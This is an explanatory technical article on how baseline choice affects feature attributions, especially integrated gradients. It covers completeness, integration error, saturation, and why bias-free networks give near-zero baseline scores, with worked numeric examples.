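# Baselines with a near-zero prediction and the completeness of feature attributions

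## What is a baseline in feature attribution?

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. An attribution method takes the model and one input, and returns a number for how much each feature of the input contributed to the output. A feature might be a pixel of an image, a word of a sentence, or an entry on a loan application. Many of these methods compare the input with a reference input, called the baseline. For a photograph, the baseline is often a black image.

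The baseline matters because the attributions usually add up to the model's output on the photograph minus its output on the baseline, here a black image. If the output on the black image is close to zero, the attributions add up to nearly the whole output on the photograph, and one can read them as shares of that output. A baseline of this kind is a near-zero baseline.

### The attribution problem

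*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) represents a deep network as a function $F$ that takes $n$ numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and returns a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a picture shows a fireboat. An attribution of the prediction at $x$, relative to a baseline input $x'$, is a list of $n$ numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$. The baseline is therefore part of the definition, whichever method computes the numbers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, keeps the same set-up. It links the reference, or baseline, to the question "Compared to what?" and treats it as one of five choices that determine what an attribution means.

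The score can sit on more than one scale. A classifier normally computes one raw number per class, called a logit, and then turns the list of logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\text{softmax}(z)_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Sundararajan and colleagues define $F$ to have outputs between 0 and 1, whereas Sarpong and Commey explain the logit.

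A typical layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the results, and adds a constant called the bias term, which doesn't depend on the input. Bias terms are why a network can give a non-zero score even when every input feature is zero.

### Why credit needs a comparison

Sundararajan and colleagues argue for using a baseline by appealing to how people assign blame. When we blame an outcome on a cause, we compare it, usually implicitly, with what would have happened without that cause. Someone who blames a crash on an icy road is thinking of the same drive on a dry one. In a network, the baseline input represents the absence of the cause, as the dry road does in this example.

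*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites a review by Miller, who found that people explain an event by contrasting it with another event that did not occur ("Why P rather than Q?"). In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) apply this idea to attributions, which they interpret as explaining the prediction at an input in contrast to the prediction at a reference input. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, argue that measurements in general need a reference. A car's speed, for example, has no meaning until we say what it is relative to, but we rarely notice this because everyone assumes it is relative to the road.

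A small linear model shows what the comparison adds. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, imagine that capital in ten years depends on two investments:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

The coefficients show that the next dollar would return far more in $x_2$ than in $x_1$. But suppose an investor has put \$100,000 into $x_1$ and \$1,000 into $x_2$, and asks how much each investment contributed to the final \$115,000. The natural answer is \$105,000 for $x_1$ and \$10,000 for $x_2$, which puts $x_1$ ahead. This answer depends on a baseline, which here is an investor who put in nothing. Deciding where to put the next dollar requires no baseline, because it concerns only what happens near the current position.

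It is often unclear what "nothing" means as an input to a neural network. The network requires a value in every input slot and, as Ancona and colleagues point out, current architectures offer no way to remove a feature without retraining. One can only simulate a feature's absence by putting a stand-in value in its slot. That value must come from the same range as real values, so it is ambiguous. For example, a black pixel may stand for a missing pixel, or it may be part of a black cat. The usual word for the state that the stand-in value is supposed to represent is missingness.

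### Why the gradient at the input is not enough

One could avoid using a baseline by looking only at the input itself. The gradient of the output gives one rate of change per feature, which is how fast the output changes when that feature changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. In a linear model, these rates are the coefficients. People who debug linear models routinely multiply each coefficient by the value of its feature, so it is reasonable to try multiplying each gradient by its input value in a deep network.

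Sundararajan and colleagues show how this fails with a network of one variable:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

Here $\text{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The function is $f(x) = x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The output rises from 0 to 1, and the whole rise must be due to $x$, the only feature. But the function is flat at 2, so the gradient there is zero, and gradient times input gives $x$ an attribution of $0 \times 2 = 0$. This violates a requirement that Sundararajan and colleagues call Sensitivity, which says that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and have different predictions, that feature must get a non-zero attribution.

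This flattening is called saturation, and it occurs in real networks as well as toy functions. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, as the input moves in small steps from a baseline image to a photograph. The output for the correct class climbs early, then levels off and barely changes as the input nears the full photograph. The gradient at the photograph therefore describes a part of the path where the output is nearly constant.

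Deleting features one at a time instead of using the gradient doesn't help either. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) describe a network with two inputs whose output grows with their sum until the sum reaches 1, then stays constant. When both inputs are 1, the gradient is zero for each. Setting just one of them to 0 doesn't change the output, because the other keeps the sum at 1. The output falls only when both are set to 0.

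Bias terms cause a different problem. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single ReLU unit with a bias of −10, whose output is $\text{ReLU}(x - 10)$. At $x = 9.99$, the output and gradient times input are both 0. At $x = 10.01$, the output is only 0.01, but gradient times input is 10.01. The remaining −10 goes to the bias term, which isn't a feature.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients (IG) as the remedy. Instead of taking the gradient at $x$ alone, IG takes it at every point on the straight line from the baseline to the input:

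$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The variable $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For an image with a black baseline, increasing $\alpha$ raises the brightness from zero to normal. The integral is the average of feature $i$'s gradient along this line, and the factor in front, $x_i - x_i'$, is how much the feature changes from baseline to input. The attribution is the product of the two, just as average speed times hours gives miles.

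The distance factor can look like an arbitrary extra, but it comes straight from the chain rule. As $\alpha$ increases, the output changes at a rate of

$$\sum_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - x_i')$$

which has one term per feature, and $\text{IG}_i$ is feature $i$'s term accumulated over the whole path. (Added together, the attributions come to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.) It also follows that a feature whose value is the same in the input and in the baseline gets exactly zero.

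For the one-variable network, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 1/2. The distance is 2, so the attribution is $2 \times 1/2 = 1$, which is the whole rise in the output. In the two-input network of Shrikumar and colleagues, with both inputs going from 0 to 1 together, each gradient is again 1 for half the path, so each input gets 1/2. For the unit with the bias of −10, IG with a zero baseline gives $x$ an attribution of 0.01 at $x = 10.01$. The attribution doesn't jump as $x$ passes 10, and the bias gets no attribution.

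For a real network nobody can do the integral by hand, so software replaces it with a finite sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x_i') \times \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

The one-variable example gives 0.8 instead of 1 with five points, and 0.99 with 101 points. The shortfall is integration error. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually reduce this error to within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because its network was highly nonlinear. If $m = 1$ and the baseline is all zeros, the sum equals the gradient at the input times the input. Cui and Fan observe that this makes gradient times input a one-step version of IG, with a zero baseline that its users may not know they have chosen.

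A feature attribution depends on the baseline as well as the input. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, where the output is 1. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, both features change from 0 to 1, each has an average gradient of 1/2, and IG gives 1/2 to each. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, the first feature doesn't change, so it gets 0 and the second gets 1. The model and the prediction are the same in both cases, and $F$ is 0 at both baselines. Both attributions are correct, because each credits the features for the change from its own baseline.

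### The usual baselines

Practitioners draw on a fairly short list.

- All zeros. For images this is normally the black image, which Sundararajan and colleagues used both for photographs and for retinal scans. For text it is the zero embedding, an embedding being the list of numbers that represents a word inside the network. In their translation example they zeroed every word but kept the markers for the start and end of the sentence, and for molecules they zeroed the features of atoms and pairs of atoms.
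- A plain image of another colour. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) lists white next to black and average images as common choices for natural pictures.
- The data mean. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses an image filled with the mean of each colour channel. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses the mean state of the physical system under study.
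- A blurred copy of the input, which keeps the broad patches of colour and removes the detail.
- Random noise, either uniform over the valid range of pixel values or Gaussian. This is also in use outside images: *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), on detecting depression from brain recordings, runs IG once with a zero signal and once with Gaussian noise that has the mean and variance of the training data.
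- One or more examples from the training data. Averaging the attributions over many baselines gives what amounts to a baseline distribution.

Some fields have their own baselines. For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues either fill each position with the background frequencies of the four letters or shuffle the original sequence several times and average the results. They suggest choosing a baseline by asking what one wants to measure differences against.

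They were writing about their own method, DeepLIFT, not IG. DeepLIFT runs the network on a reference input, records every neuron's activation, compares these with the activations for the actual input, and passes the differences back through the network. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) defines Baseline Shapley, which also depends on a reference and works for any model, with or without gradients. It starts from the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and averages each feature's effect on the output over all possible orders. On the two-input network above, whichever feature goes first gets the full credit of 1 and the other gets 0, so each averages 1/2, the same as with IG. DeepLIFT and Baseline Shapley both divide up $F(x) - F(x')$, so the score at the baseline matters for them as it does for IG.

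Computing the score at the baseline takes a single run of the network on $x'$. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend that developers check that this score is near zero before using IG. Their reason is that one can then interpret the attributions as a function of the input alone. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for attribution methods on molecules, reports a similar check, in which all of its networks predict that the target pattern is absent from an all-zero input. Cui and Fan, however, think that the choice of baseline should disregard the output altogether.

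## What does completeness guarantee, and what does a near-zero baseline add?

The advice to check the baseline score is based on completeness, which holds for any baseline score. A near-zero score affects only how one can interpret the attributions.

### The theorem and its proof

In symbols, completeness is the equation

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

The proof follows the output along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Let $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$, so that $g(0) = F(x')$ and $g(1) = F(x)$. The slope $g'(\alpha)$ is the chain-rule sum behind the IG formula, with one term, $\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x_i - x_i')$, for each feature. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the total change in a function is the integral of its slope. Hence

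$$F(x) - F(x') = \int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\, d\alpha = \sum_i (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha = \sum_i \text{IG}_i(x)$$

The proof does not depend on the value of $F(x')$ or on what $x'$ looks like. The attributions therefore sum to $F(x) - F(x')$ whether the baseline is a black image, noise, or a photograph of something else, as *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* also notes. This holds even when the baseline is the input itself, since every attribution and the difference are then zero. Changing the baseline can change the difference and how IG divides it among the features.

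Sarpong and Commey treat the baseline score as an offset, which amounts to writing the same equation as

$$F(x) = F(x') + \sum_i \text{IG}_i(x)$$

The offset is the part of the output that was there before any feature changed, and no feature gets credit for it.

### The condition on F

The fundamental theorem of calculus doesn't apply to every function. Sundararajan and colleagues require $F$ to be continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere, meaning that the points where it isn't differentiable take up no volume. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, show that this condition is too weak to guarantee completeness. Their first counterexample is Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero at almost every point. The integral of the slope is 0, so IG would attribute 0 to the only feature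 even though the output rises by 1. Their second is $\max(x, y)$, which has no partial derivatives where $x = y$, and therefore none anywhere on the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$.

Lerma and Lucas prove the theorem under stricter conditions. $F$ must be Lipschitz continuous, meaning there is a constant $K$ such that moving the input a distance $d$ never changes the output by more than $Kd$. This excludes the staircase. $F$ must also be differentiable at almost every point of the particular path, which excludes the diagonal of $\max(x, y)$.

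The Lipschitz condition was chosen to fit the functions that common deep networks compute. The path condition holds for some pairs of baseline and input but not others. If two pixels equal each other in the baseline and also in the input, they stay equal all along the line between the two images, so a layer that takes their maximum has a tie at every step. Software breaks the tie by a convention, such as passing the whole gradient to one pixel. For $\max(x, y)$, the attributions still sum to 1 because both inputs rise at the same rate, but the split between them is arbitrary.

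### What completeness leaves open

Completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions. A rule that assigned the whole difference in prediction to the first pixel of every image would satisfy it. For this reason, *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) corrects the claim by Sundararajan and colleagues, in the original IG paper, that completeness implies Sensitivity. Sensitivity requires that if only one feature differs from the baseline and the prediction changes, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. The implication holds for IG because IG gives zero to every unchanged feature, which leaves the whole difference to the one that changed, but the first-pixel rule shows that it doesn't hold for attribution methods in general.

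The attributions also depend on the path from the baseline to the input. Lerma and Lucas take $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ and join $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ by a curve instead of a straight line. The first feature's attribution is the area under the curve and the second's is the area above it. The two areas make up the unit square, so the attributions sum to 1 for any such curve. Along $x_2 = x_1^2$ they are 1/3 and 2/3, while along the straight line they are 1/2 each.

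*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) starts from completeness and divides the same total more finely. It continues the chain rule through every layer to give a number for each route from an input, through one neuron per layer, to the output. These numbers also sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. In a small network for handwritten digits, one neuron was highly active on images of a 3 but contributed little to the score for "3", because large positive and negative contributions along its 16,384 routes to the output nearly cancelled. Large positive and negative pixel attributions can also cancel to a small sum.

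### One function and three baselines

A function of two features is enough to show what the baseline changes:

$$F(a, b) = \text{sigmoid}(4a + 2b - 4), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A network with a single output unit has weights of 4 and 2 and a bias of −4. At the input $(1,1)$ it returns sigmoid(2), which is 0.881.

With the baseline $(0,0)$, the score is sigmoid(−4), or 0.018, and the attributions must sum to 0.863. Both features change by the same amount, and the gradient for $a$ is twice the gradient for $b$ at every point because their coefficients are 4 and 2. So $a$ gets two thirds of the total, or 0.575, and $b$ gets one third, or 0.288.

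With the baseline $(1,0)$, the score is sigmoid(0), or 0.5. Only $b$ changes along the path, so $a$ gets 0 and $b$ gets the whole difference of 0.381. The baseline $(0,1)$ reverses these attributions.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Attribution of $a$ | Attribution of $b$ | Sum | Share of the output left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.018 | 0.575 | 0.288 | 0.863 | 2% |
| (0,1) | 0.119 | 0.762 | 0 | 0.762 | 14% |
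| (1,0) | 0.500 | 0 | 0.381 | 0.381 | 57% |

Completeness holds in every row. With the first baseline, it is nearly accurate to say that the model's 0.881 consists of 0.575 from $a$ and 0.288 from $b$. With the last, we would have to say that $b$ supplied 0.381 of the 0.881 and $a$ supplied nothing. That is a poor account of the output, because $a = 1$ was already part of the baseline and helped raise its score to 0.5. The attributions are correct only for the narrower question of why the model returns 0.881 rather than 0.5.

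### Near zero compared with what?

The relevant figure is $F(x')/F(x)$, the fraction of the output that the attributions leave out. For the baseline $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,1)$, it is 2%. With the same baseline and the input $(0.1, 0.06)$, the model returns 0.030. The baseline score is still 0.018, which is 60% of this smaller output, so the attributions of the two features sum to only 0.012.

The same thing happens when a classifier gives the class in question a low probability. A black image that scores 0.001 for "fireboat" is a near-zero baseline for a photograph that scores 0.95, but not for one that scores 0.002. Checking a baseline once per model is therefore not enough. If the baseline scores higher than the input, the attributions sum to a negative number even though the output is positive, so they can't be read as shares of the output.

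### Subtracting a constant

Suppose someone wants to keep the baseline $(1,0)$ but have it score 0 instead of 0.5. They can define a new output, $G = F - 0.5$, which is 0 at $(1,0)$ and 0.381 at $(1,1)$. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the gradients, so IG returns the same attributions, 0 and 0.381, which now sum to $G(1,1)$.

The trick works for any model and any baseline, since $F(x) - F(x')$ is always zero at $x'$. It also works for any other attribution method that satisfies two axioms listed by Lundstrom and colleagues, Linearity and Dummy. Linearity requires the attributions for a weighted sum of two functions to be the same weighted sum of their attributions. Dummy requires zero attribution for any feature that a function doesn't depend on. A constant $c$ doesn't depend on any feature, so its attributions are all zero by Dummy, and $F - c$ therefore has the same attributions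 as $F$ by Linearity.

For a fixed baseline, the near-zero condition affects how the attributions can be interpreted, but not their values. The subtraction changes the quantity they explain to $G$, the amount by which the probability exceeds 0.5, which may not be what the user wanted to know. (Whether to measure that quantity as a probability or as a logit is a further choice.) Replacing the baseline, however, can change every attribution, even when the old and new baselines have equal scores.

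### What a percentage presupposes

It is natural to read attributions as shares because IG corresponds to the Aumann-Shapley method in economics, which divides the cost of a project among the people who use it. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this theory assumes $F(0) = 0$, meaning that there is nothing to pay if nobody demands anything. It also assumes that extra demand never lowers the cost, so nobody's share is negative. Under these assumptions, the shares add up to the total cost. Deep networks need not satisfy either assumption, because their score at the baseline can be anything and a feature can lower the output.

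Both differences are relevant to an example in the original paper. Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG, with their all-zero baseline, to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. For one molecule, they report that bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs contributed −3%.

Their justification is that the attributions add up to the final prediction score. Under the theorem they cite, the attributions add up to the score minus the baseline score, so the percentages are shares of the score only if the network returns almost zero for the zeroed molecule. If it returned 0.2 for the zeroed molecule and 0.8 for the real one, bonded pairs with a total attribution of 0.276 would account for 46% of the difference but only 34.5% of the score.

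The two groups of pairs add up to 43%. The other 57% can all be attributed to single-atom features only if both the baseline score and the integration error are negligible. Otherwise, part of that 57% belongs to no feature.

Attributions can be negative, as the −3% shows, so the positive ones can total more than 100%, and the percentages aren't shares of a whole. The 46% is also a net figure for many pairs, some of which may have lowered the score.

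The percentages can still be useful. Sundararajan and colleagues value completeness most where someone uses the score as a number, such as when a model sets an insurance premium from a person's credit features. A customer who asks why she pays \$1,000 would want the parts to add up. But if the baseline premium is \$400, the attributions explain only the other \$600, so it would be wrong to call a \$300 attribution "half the premium".

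### The computed sum

Everything so far concerns the exact integral, but the finite sum that software computes usually differs from $F(x) - F(x')$. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this gap is exactly the integration error in the total, so the baseline score does not contribute to it.

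In the sigmoid example, the slope of the output along the path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ is $6F(1-F)$. The usual formula takes the slope at the end of each step, so with a single step the total is just the slope at the input, 0.63, instead of the correct 0.863. With five steps, the slopes are 0.32, 0.84, 1.44, 1.28 and 0.63, and the total is their average, 0.90.

| Steps | Computed sum | Integration error | Baseline score |
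|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.630 | −0.233 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 0.904 | +0.041 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.886 | +0.023 | 0.018 |
| 20 | 0.875 | +0.012 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 0.865 | +0.003 | 0.018 |
| Exact integral | 0.863 | 0 | 0.018 |

Adding steps removes the integration error but doesn't change the baseline score. At ten steps, the computed sum is 0.886. The correct target is 0.863, which is the model's output of 0.881 minus the baseline score. The sum is therefore off by 0.023, but it differs from the output by only 0.005 because the baseline score offsets most of the error. Someone who compared the sum with the output would think the calculation had nearly converged, and would then see the agreement get worse as they added steps.

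From five steps on, the error roughly halves each time the number of steps doubles. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) finds the same pattern for a variant of IG on synthetic data with 100 features. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) gives a bound with this behaviour for the formula that takes slopes at the end of each step:

$$|\text{integration error}| \le \frac{L\,\|x - x'\|^2}{2m}$$

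$m$ is the number of steps, and $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change along the path. The bound can be loose. For the sigmoid with five steps, it is about 0.37, nine times the actual error. $L$ is also unknown for most networks, so people measure the gap instead of predicting it.

The original rule of thumb is 20 to 300 steps for 5% accuracy, but the error varies a lot within that range. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, computed IG for about 40,000 photographs that the image classifier Inception-v3 had labelled correctly. The average relative error was 71% with 16 evenly spaced points, 37% with 32, 17% with 64 and 6.6% with 128, which is still above 5%.

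The gap can also vary between inputs to the same model. On a dataset with 6,941 features, *Causal Integrated Gradients* reports a median gap of 0.003 for ordinary IG, but the largest gap was about 200,000 times the smallest. It therefore makes sense to use extra integration points only where they are needed. *XU-RS* (2026), a study of language models, used 512 points for 123 of its baselines and 2,048 for the other five. That was 28% of the points it would have needed using 2,048 for every baseline.

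A better integration formula also reduces the error. For the five-step sigmoid, averaging the slopes at the two ends of each step (the trapezoidal rule) gives 0.851, which cuts the error from 0.041 to 0.012. Feng and colleagues also change the network. They build a graph network, which takes structures such as molecules as inputs, entirely from operations that keep the output a polynomial of the inputs. With $L$ blocks, the gradient along the path is a polynomial of degree at most $2^L - 1$. Gauss-Legendre quadrature, whose points and weights are chosen to suit polynomials, integrates it exactly with $2^{L-1}$ points, so their four-block network needed eight. The remaining gap was rounding error, and accuracy was within a percentage point of a standard network's or better on all five test datasets. The method doesn't cover ReLU units or softmax probabilities, and they caution that exact integration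 doesn't guarantee an explanation that matches the truth in a given application.

### Short steep stretches

Evenly spaced points work badly when the output rises mostly in a small part of the path. Multiplying both weights of the sigmoid example by ten gives $\text{sigmoid}(40a + 20b - 4)$. The baseline $(0,0)$ still scores 0.018 and the input $(1,1)$ scores almost exactly 1, so the attributions should sum to 0.982. But the output passes 0.99 by $\alpha = 0.15$ and is nearly flat after that. With five steps, the first point is at $\alpha = 0.2$, after the rise, and the computed sum is 0.004. Twenty steps place three points on the rise and give 0.926, and a hundred steps give 0.976.

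Real classifiers behave similarly. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, followed the logit of the correct class along the path for 2,500 photographs. The logit completed 90% of its rise from the baseline, on average, 28% of the way along for Inception-v3, 38% for ResNet-50 and 49% for VGG-19. Swain and Singhi found that for IG on Inception-v3 the gradients change fastest near $\alpha = 0.1$, which they attribute to the image becoming bright enough for the network to recognise. They used 200 photographs to find where the gradients vary most, then placed their points more densely there for all the others. This lowered the average error from 71% to 40% with 16 points, but made almost no difference with 128.

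The flat part of the path causes another problem, which does not show up in the sum of the attributions. Miglani and colleagues split the integral at the 90% point, so by completeness the attributions from the first part sum to 90% of the total difference and those from the second part to 10%. Yet the second part's attribution vector was on average about 2.5 times as long as the first part's for Inception-v3, and about 1.7 to 1.8 times as long for the other two networks. The gradients in the flat stretch are far from zero, and they accumulate because the stretch is long. They contribute little to the sum only because positive and negative values cancel.

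The finished attribution map therefore resembled the second part more than the first. For Inception-v3, the map's cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.88 with the second part and 0.63 with the first.

Miglani and colleagues suggest keeping only the first part, a variant they call Split IG. They tested it by erasing pixels in order of their attributions and watching the output. On this test, Split IG ranked pixels better than full IG for all three networks. Its attributions also changed less when they added slight noise to the image. But Split IG is less complete, because its attributions leave out a tenth of the difference as well as the baseline score. The ranking result also depends on the erasure test, which uses its own zero baseline to fill in the missing pixels.

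### Checking the numbers

Errors in individual attributions can cancel in the sum, just as the attributions themselves can. Swain and Singhi note that the gap in the total is therefore only a lower bound on the total error across features. For $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 + 2x_2 - x_2^2$ with the baseline $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,1)$, the output rises from 0 to 2, and the exact attributions are 1 and 1. A single step gives 2 and 0, so both attributions are wrong even though their sum is correct and the baseline score is zero.

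A reasonable check therefore looks at more than the sum:

1. Run the model on $x$ and on $x'$, using the same output that the attributions explain, and work out $F(x')/F(x)$. If the ratio is a few per cent or less, one can describe the attributions as shares of the output. If it is larger, describe them as shares of the difference and state both scores.
2. Compute the attributions and compare their sum with $F(x) - F(x')$, not with $F(x)$. If the gap is more than about 5%, increase the number of steps, as Sundararajan and colleagues advise.
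3. Measure that gap against the difference. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* suggests comparing it with the size of the output, which amounts to the same thing for a near-zero baseline but is too lenient for others. With the baseline $(1,0)$ in the sigmoid example, a gap of 0.02 is 2.3% of the output and 5.3% of the difference.
4. Double the number of steps and see whether the individual attributions move. This catches errors that cancel in the sum.
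5. Plot the output along the path, as Miglani and colleagues recommend. A short steep rise calls for more points in that stretch, and a long flat one is a reason to compare the result with Split IG.

Anyone who publishes the result should include enough detail for readers to repeat these steps. Sarpong and Commey's proposed reporting checklist includes the output explained, the baseline, the path and number of steps, and the approximation error. It doesn't list the baseline score separately, though readers need that score to tell how much of the output the attributions cover.

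## Why do most deep networks have a baseline with a near-zero prediction?

Sundararajan and colleagues write, just after their completeness theorem, that most deep networks allow a baseline with a score near zero. They give the black image as an example for image models, but no proof or measurements. Simple arithmetic supports the claim for classifiers with many classes, and one can prove a version of it for networks without bias terms. Some designs that are now common weaken both arguments.

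### Counting classes

Softmax probabilities are positive and sum to one. If $m$ classes each have a probability above $t$, their total is more than $mt$, so $mt$ must be less than 1. ImageNet, a photo collection used to train many image classifiers, has 1,000 classes. On any one input, at most 19 of them can have a probability above 5% and at most 99 can have one above 1%, so at least 901 must be at or below 1%.

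A classifier with many classes gives most of them a near-zero probability on any input, blank or not. If a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.95 for "elephant", the other 999 classes share the remaining 0.05, so that photograph is a near-zero baseline for most of them. Some near-zero baseline is therefore easy to find, but it's harder to tell whether an input with no content, such as a black image, can serve as one.

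The argument gets weaker as the number of classes falls. A network that scores all $K$ classes equally gives each of them $1/K$. If the score being explained is 0.95, this baseline score is 0.1% of it with 1,000 classes, about 1% with 100 and 10.5% with 10. With two classes it is 53%, so two-class models need separate treatment.

Even with 1,000 classes, the class being explained may be one of the few that the network favours for a blank input. People usually explain the class that the network ranked highest for the photograph, so the counting argument is least reliable for photographs that resemble the baseline. Suppose that most training photographs of spotlights are dark, and that the network gives a black image a probability of 0.30 for "spotlight". For a photograph that scores 0.90 as a spotlight, a third of the output is already present at the baseline. The same network might give the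 black image a probability of 0.0005 for "fireboat", in which case the black image would work well as a baseline for photographs of fireboats.

A single run on the blank input gives the scores for all classes, so it is easy to list the classes for which that baseline is unsuitable. This list is needed even if black images generally score near zero.

Some networks give a separate yes-or-no score for each label. These scores don't have to sum to one, so they could all be low or all be high on a blank input, depending on what the network learned. Training a network to detect a pattern encourages low scores when the pattern is missing. But few training sets contain blank inputs, so training doesn't guarantee a low score on one.

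### Networks without bias terms

Removing the bias terms makes the result at the zero input exact. Each hidden layer of a plain ReLU network computes

$$h_l = \text{ReLU}(W_l h_{l-1} + b_l)$$

where $h_0$ is the input, $W_l$ holds the layer's weights and $b_l$ its biases. Set every bias to zero and feed in $h_0 = 0$. The first layer returns $\text{ReLU}(0) = 0$, so the second layer also receives zeros and returns zeros, and so on up to the last layer. The logits are the last layer's weights times a vector of zeros, so they are all zero. Softmax then gives each class

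$$\frac{e^0}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^0} = \frac{1}{K}$$

This is true for any weights, whether or not the network has been trained. The proof also works for any activation function that returns 0 at 0, as Ancona and colleagues note. This includes the hyperbolic tangent but not the sigmoid, which returns 0.5 at 0.

The baseline score is exactly zero only if $F$ is a logit. If $F$ is a probability, the baseline score is $1/K$ for $K$ classes, which is negligible only when $K$ is large.

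ReLU has a further property that makes IG very simple in these networks. For any $\alpha \ge 0$, $\text{ReLU}(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(z)$. Multiplication by weights has the same property, as do average pooling and max pooling, which summarise a patch of values by its mean or its largest value. A bias-free network built from these parts therefore satisfies

$$F(\alpha x) = \alpha F(x)$$

for each logit. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x_i$ gives $\alpha$ times the gradient at $\alpha x$ on the left, and $\alpha$ times the gradient at $x$ on the right. The gradient is therefore the same everywhere on the line from zero to the input, apart from the endpoint at zero. Its average along the line is just the gradient at the input, and

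$$\text{IG}_i(x) = x_i \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

This is gradient times input, the method that failed on the small networks used to motivate IG. Each of those networks had a constant term, such as the −10 in $\text{ReLU}(x - 10)$. Without constants, gradient times input satisfies completeness. For example, $F(a, b) = \text{ReLU}(2a - b) + 3\,\text{ReLU}(b)$ returns 10 at the input $(3, 2)$. The gradient there is 2 for each feature, so the attributions are 6 and 4, which sum to the output.

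### How much accuracy do the biases buy?

The proof would be of little use if networks needed biases to work. In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) tested whether they do by training three image classifiers on ImageNet, each with and without biases. They wanted attributions fast enough to compute at every training step, so they could penalise a network for relying on unwanted features. IG normally takes dozens or hundreds of gradient calculations, but it takes only one in a network without biases.

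| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without | Gap between gradient times input and IG, with biases | Gap without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 (2015) | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 (2016) | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. The last two columns give the average difference between the two attributions of a feature, relative to the size of its IG attribution. The two methods disagree almost completely when the networks have biases, but without biases they agree up to the error of approximating the integral, as the proof implies.

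Hesse and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as marginal. That is fair for VGG16, which loses 0.19 percentage points, but less so for ResNet-50, the most accurate of the three, which loses 1.44 points. Its error rate rises by about a fifth, from 7.44% to 8.88%. In a second test, on a small network that predicts ten-year survival from medical survey data, removing the biases made almost no difference. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the networks learn some form of averaging that compensates for the missing biases, but they don't test this. They advise checking that a model can do without biases before using the method on it.

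These designs were already several years old in 2021, and the ResNet-50 was a 2019 variant that trains without the normalisation layers that the standard version relies on. The results therefore provide little evidence about the transformer models that have since become common in vision and language.

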